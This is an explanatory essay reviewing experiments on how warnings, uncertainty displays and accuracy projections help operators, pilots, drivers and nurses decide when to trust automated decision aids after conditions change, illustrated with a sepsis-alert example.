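When conditions change, a warning can alert users that the situation is unusual, so that they examine the system's advice more closely. A performance projection can help them decide whether to keep following it. The experiments below mostly test warnings, or displays of uncertainty that work like warnings. The earliest come from research on military operators, pilots and drivers.

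### Operators choosing between plans

In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), students directed simulated unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent. For each mission, they could accept the agent's recommended plan or choose an alternative. Following the three-level transparency model, the displays showed the plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasons, or the plan and reasons with projections and their uncertainty. For example, the highest-level display included a note that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain, and the vehicle's icon became partly transparent.

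The table shows the results from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency. The figures in the first row are derived from the increases the review reports.

| Display | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected the recommendation when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
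| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Adding projections and uncertainty raised correct rejections by 14 points and correct acceptances by 2, so participants did not simply become more suspicious of every plan. They also took no longer to decide and reported no extra workload.

Such a display helps more when the agent is wrong more often. Assuming the rates in the table stay the same, the extra information raises correct decisions from 85% to about 88% when the agent is right 90% of the time, and from 79% to about 86% when it is right only 60% of the time. But with an agent that is right 90% of the time, operators would do slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

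The experiment tested these displays under favourable conditions, because the supporting information was always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may misjudge what it is uncertain about. For example, it may warn an operator about fog when the real problem is a faulty sensor.

### Why other displays helped less

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), who developed the transparency model themselves, report in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara examined five studies and concluded more cautiously that reasons often help, but projections and uncertainty do not reliably add to the benefit.

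One likely explanation is that information about uncertainty helps people most when it can affect a choice. Mercado's participants could switch to the other plan if the agent was unsure about something important. In experiments by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Projections helped them understand the robot's reasons and predict its next state, but adding information about uncertainty did not improve their understanding further. They had no plans to choose between, and they were tested on what they knew about the robot, not on how well they made a decision.

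Differences in experimental design may also explain why Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, found no gain in situation awareness with a similar robot. They divided 45 students into three groups, each with a different display. In the later experiment, reported in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), each participant used all four displays. Comparing each person's results across displays makes a modest difference easier to detect. Boyce and colleagues also added projections and uncertainty together, so they could not tell whether one helped and the other hindered.

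Extra information can also do harm when its meaning is unclear. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), participants guided a three-vehicle convoy with help from an agent that recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. In the first experiment, participants knew about possible events on their current route but not on the alternative. Those who saw the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation, but adding the report's age removed this benefit.

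An operator who receives an hour-old report of fog has to guess whether the fog has lifted. Similarly, a nurse who sees a note that a sepsis alert was trained on three-year-old records could be left not knowing what that age implies for tonight's patients. In Wright's second experiment, participants had information about both routes. They rejected more recommendations regardless of the display, and the agent's reasons made little difference. Independent information about the situation may therefore protect people better than a fuller explanation from the agent.

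Displays also differ in how much time and effort they take to use. When Stowers and colleagues repeated Mercado's experiment with a changed interface and showed uncertainty separately from other projections, participants again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to decide and rated that version the least usable. Bhaskara notes that the study did not fully report its statistics. In a target-identification experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2014), information about uncertainty improved accuracy but slowed decisions and increased workload. Such a delay is less of a problem for an operator with a minute to choose a plan than for a driver with seconds to react.

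### Pilots and drivers

Pilots and drivers have to judge an automated system while conditions are changing. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) argues that operators often know only a system's overall reliability, so they have difficulty deciding when to follow it. For example, an aid that advises pilots about ice on the aircraft might be right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time in common conditions and 50% in rare ones. A pilot who knows only the 80% figure will trust the aid too little in common conditions and too much in rare ones.

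McGuirl and Sarter therefore tested a display that continually updated the aid's confidence in its ability to do its task. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* lists their experiment among those in which showing uncertainty improved how well people and machines performed together. The benefit depends on the aid's confidence falling when its accuracy does. If an unfamiliar kind of icing made the aid less accurate without lowering its confidence, the display would keep overstating the aid's reliability.

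Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tested a live display of a self-driving car's uncertainty with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while participants searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to 90 metres. In one of the two conditions, the display showed the car's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened and flashed red at each increase.

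Near the end, the system asked the driver to take control because of a stopped vehicle ahead. At 70 mph, the driver had 7 seconds, or about 220 metres, before impact. If visibility was still 90 metres, a driver who waited to see the vehicle would have had only about 3 of those seconds left.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision during the takeover | 1.64 seconds | 2.77 seconds |
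| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 seconds | 2.09 seconds |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. The display probably helped drivers more by preparing them to react well than by speeding up their first reaction. Drivers with the display spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road during the 40 seconds of thick fog before the takeover request than during the 40 seconds of good visibility before that. Drivers without it did not significantly change where they looked.

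Among drivers without the display, trust ratings did not vary with visibility, even though these drivers could have looked up and seen the fog and the researchers had told everyone that automated driving can fail. They may not have realised that fog affects the car's sensors as well as human eyes. If so, mentioning this in the training might have provided some of the display's benefit. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing that fog matters from the effect of seeing a live measure of it.

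Drivers had to attend to the display throughout the drive, and before the takeover they spent about 12% of their time looking at it. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in good visibility, and reported more effort. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice at the edge of their vision. Simpler signals have also helped. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a stylised uncertain face in unclear situations, which increased the time to collision.

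Drivers might also learn to ignore a display that usually shows no cause for concern. In the heartbeat experiment, the only failure came when the display showed the greatest uncertainty. A failure in clear weather, with the heartbeat at 50, would have tested whether a reassuring display makes drivers less careful. Other conditions also matter, such as the timing of requests, the driver's other tasks and the design of alerts. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze write in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* that researchers often study these factors in isolation, although the factors depend on one another.

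### Familiar and unusual cases together

The reliability of a sepsis alert in a pandemic is harder to convey than that of a system in fog. On the same ward, the alert may be reliable for a patient with an ordinary infection but unreliable for a patient with the new virus in the next bed.

People find it hard to adjust an AI's predictions correctly when they see both familiar cases and outliers, which are cases unlike the AI's training data. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied this in *Warnings and Endorsements*. The best adjustment was larger for outliers than for familiar cases, but participants who saw both kinds adjusted them too similarly. Their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

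Therefore, if someone who saw one kind of case was off by 10 units, someone who saw the mixture was off by about 24 to 28. People who saw only outliers did not have this difficulty, which suggests a uniform change is easier to handle than a partial one. People may make fewer misjudgements in a hospital where every patient has changed than in one where a third have.

A second experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements* tested a warning on cases with outlier input values and an endorsement on familiar cases. On average, the warning reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If participants started out as far off as those in the first experiment, the two messages together would reduce the distance from 24–28 units to about 12–14, removing most of the extra error that the mixture caused.

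Endorsements probably help because a missing warning may mean either that the case is familiar or that nobody checked. In a third experiment, both warnings and endorsements still worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data, where a simple split between familiar and unusual is most artificial.

A system can also mark unusual cases with a score. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park et al., 2021) converted a measure of how far a case lay from the training data into a "confidence score" for users of health software. The score helped participants rely on high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones when they made a medical decision. Despite its name, the score measures how familiar a case is, not how likely the answer is to be right. A familiar case can still be difficult, and the system may handle some unfamiliar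 ones well.

These messages depend on whether the inputs look unusual, so they have the same weakness as the shift alarms described earlier. If a virus produces readings that were common in the old records but now mean something different, the software would endorse the cases that should carry a warning, which could do more harm than showing no message.

Researchers who test only familiar data can also underestimate what people contribute. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that typical experiments limit the potential of people working with AI, and they account for the AI's lower performance on unfamiliar data. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, examine how people rely on models under covariate shift. When the AI gets worse and the person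 doesn't, the person's own judgement becomes more valuable only if they know when to use it.

### What people use when nobody marks the answers

Without a warning, people have to detect a change from their own experience with the system, which is difficult when outcomes arrive late. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people then judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure of their own answers.

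In the first experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person answered, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer, but never learned which answers were correct. In the first 20 cases, which the researchers chose because people tend to feel confident about them, three versions of the model agreed with the usual human answer 40%, 70% and 100% of the time. All three were correct in 70% of these cases, so the level of agreement didn't indicate how accurate a version was.

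In the next ten cases, where people tend to be less sure, all three versions gave the same predictions. Participants relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable.

This habit can be useful after a change in conditions. Suppose the answer is yes or no, a nurse is right with probability h in cases where she feels sure, and the software is right with probability a. If their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

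ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

If the nurse's accuracy, h, is 90%, her agreement with the software falls from 74% to 58% when the software's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. She could notice this drop before any diagnoses arrive. But if the new illness causes the nurse and the software to make mistakes on the same patients, they may agree as often as before while both get worse. Judging the software by how often it agrees with her also fails if the nurse's confidence is misplaced, since she may then reject software that could correct her mistakes.

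Telling people a model's overall accuracy can stop them from judging it by how often it agrees with them. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. After that, the accuracy figure affected how much participants relied on the model, and agreement no longer had a significant effect. This is encouraging for performance projections because people responded to a single number about the whole system. However, the number described past cases, and Lu and Yin had calculated it from known answers.

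An old accuracy figure can make people slower to notice a change if they rely on it instead of comparing the software's answers with their own judgment. For example, if a hospital reports that its software was 80% accurate last year, and the software then begins to contradict nurses about patients they feel sure of, the nurses may give those contradictions too little weight.

### Does experience make a change more dangerous?

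The main argument for concern is that people learn from experience what a confidence figure means. If a change in conditions alters that meaning, they will misread the figure until they learn its new meaning, and a display that was helpful may do more harm than no display.

In *Learning to Trust*, participants gradually learned to discount an overconfident AI, which supports the first step. After an unannounced change, experienced users would be in the same position as those participants at the start, but they would also have past success as a reason to trust the figures.

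How long the record misleads them depends on how they use it. Suppose a nurse has seen n alerts marked 90%, of which 90% were right. After the change, only 60% of such alerts are right. If she averages all her experience, her estimate after m new alerts is

(0.9n + 0.6m) / (n + m)

On this account, the most experienced users adjust most slowly. The estimate falls to 75%, halfway between the old and new accuracy, only when the number of new alerts (m) equals the number of past alerts (n). A nurse with 20 past alerts would reach 75% after 20 new ones, while a nurse with 200 would need 200.

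Real users probably adjust faster than that, since participants in *Learning to Trust* changed their expectations most after surprising errors. The nurses at Michigan could also see that the number of sepsis alerts had risen, so they did not have to wait for a long series of diagnoses to notice the change. It would have been harder to notice if the number of alerts had stayed the same but more of them had been wrong.

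Adjusting quickly also has a drawback, because someone who reacts strongly to each error will sometimes abandon a system over a few chance errors. If alerts are right 90% of the time, the chance of at least two errors in ten alerts is about 26% even when nothing has changed. A warning helps by giving users a reason to put less weight on old experience when conditions change.

How often users get feedback matters as much as their habits. People can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain the next day, so someone who follows the weather closely could notice within weeks that high probabilities had become less reliable. A nurse using a sepsis alert gets feedback more slowly and may never learn what happened to patients who move to another hospital. There is therefore much more reason for concern about the sepsis alert than about the weather forecast.

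People can learn to correct for uniform overconfidence. They have more trouble when confidence figures become unreliable only for some patients, as the experiments with outliers suggest, or when high confidence starts to indicate errors, as with the reversed figures in *Learning to Trust*.

Even an improvement to the AI can mislead experienced users. Suppose a system is right in 95% of 60 routine cases and 50% of 40 difficult ones. A nurse working alone is right in 70% of each kind. She learns to follow the system in routine cases and decide the difficult ones herself. An update then makes the system better at difficult cases but slightly worse at routine ones.

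| Per 100 cases | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| System right in routine cases | 57 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| System right in difficult cases | 20 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| System alone, right | 77 | 87 |
| Nurse using her old rule, right | 85 | 79 |

The system gets 10 more decisions right per 100, but the nurse gets 6 fewer right because her rule no longer fits. If she learned to follow the system in both kinds of case, she would get 87 right. Developers who report only that the new version is more accurate would not explain why results on the ward got worse. They could avoid part of the problem by stating which kinds of case had changed and whether the system got better or worse at each.

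The argument therefore holds when a change is unannounced and feedback is slow, though the experiments support its individual parts better than the argument as a whole. *Learning to Trust* kept each AI's behaviour constant, and the experiments with outliers compared mixtures of cases instead of following people through a change. None of them measured how long experienced professionals stay misled.

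### Warning people, or telling them how much worse

A warning that conditions have changed does not show what to do about it. Take the nurse from the earlier example, who is right in 65% of cases alone and follows the AI only in the 50 cases per 100 where its confidence is high. After a change, her best choice depends on how accurate those high-confidence answers still are:

| Accuracy of high-confidence answers after the change | Right decisions if she keeps her rule | Right decisions if she ignores the AI |
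|---|---|---|
| 90% (harmless change) | 77.5 | 65 |
| 80% | 72.5 | 65 |
| 70% | 67.5 | 65 |
| 60% | 62.5 | 65 |
| 40% | 52.5 | 65 |

Ignoring the AI is better only if its accuracy has fallen below 65%. If a warning makes her ignore it when its accuracy has fallen only to 80%, she makes 7.5 fewer right decisions per 100. If the change was harmless, she makes 12.5 fewer. A bare warning can still help if it leads her to examine each case more carefully, but that takes time, and she doesn't know how much time is justified.

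A projection gives her the missing number, and it doesn't have to be exact. Suppose it is 8 points too high, close to the typical overestimate in Mishra and Liu's tests. It will lead her to the wrong choice only if the true accuracy is between 57% and 65%. In that range the two choices give similar results, so she would make at most 4 fewer right decisions per 100. With an error of 24 points, the average that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues found when projecting precision, she could make up to 12 fewer. A range would be safer than a single figure. If the whole range is above 65%, she can keep her rule, and if it is all below 65%, she can ignore the AI.

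There is little evidence that people would use an estimate of a system's future accuracy well. Mercado's display showed what was uncertain, the heartbeat changed with the fog, and the outlier messages marked unusual cases, but none of them estimated how often the system would be right under the new conditions. McGuirl and Sarter's changing confidence figure comes closer, but it showed the system's confidence in its task at the time, not its accuracy over the coming weeks.

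The closest evidence on how people respond to a number comes from experiments with stated accuracy, such as Lu and Yin's second experiment. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, addresses whether ordinary people understand how a model's accuracy on test data relates to its accuracy in use, which matters more after conditions change. A user who treats the two as the same will take "92% accurate" on a product page to mean that the model will be right for 92% of their current patients.

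*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies can make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding does not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or their joint performance with it. Users given only an overall figure still have to work out which recommendations to reject. A projection for each kind of case might help more, for instance "about 85% right for patients without respiratory symptoms and 50% for those with them". Like the warnings and endorsements, it would address this difficulty, and it would also show how much accuracy is expected to fall.

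Projections may also be easier to use than live confidence figures because people can consider them before a task. The National Academies report describes a disagreement about when to give people information on an AI system. Some researchers want it on the display in real time, because systems that learn can change after training. Others think that people under time pressure are too busy to evaluate it, and would put it in briefings before a task or reviews afterwards. Users have to divide their attention between a live confidence figure and the task, as drivers did with the heartbeat display. An estimate of how the alerts will perform this week changes slowly enough for nurses to discuss it at the start of a shift, when they have time to agree on what they will do differently.
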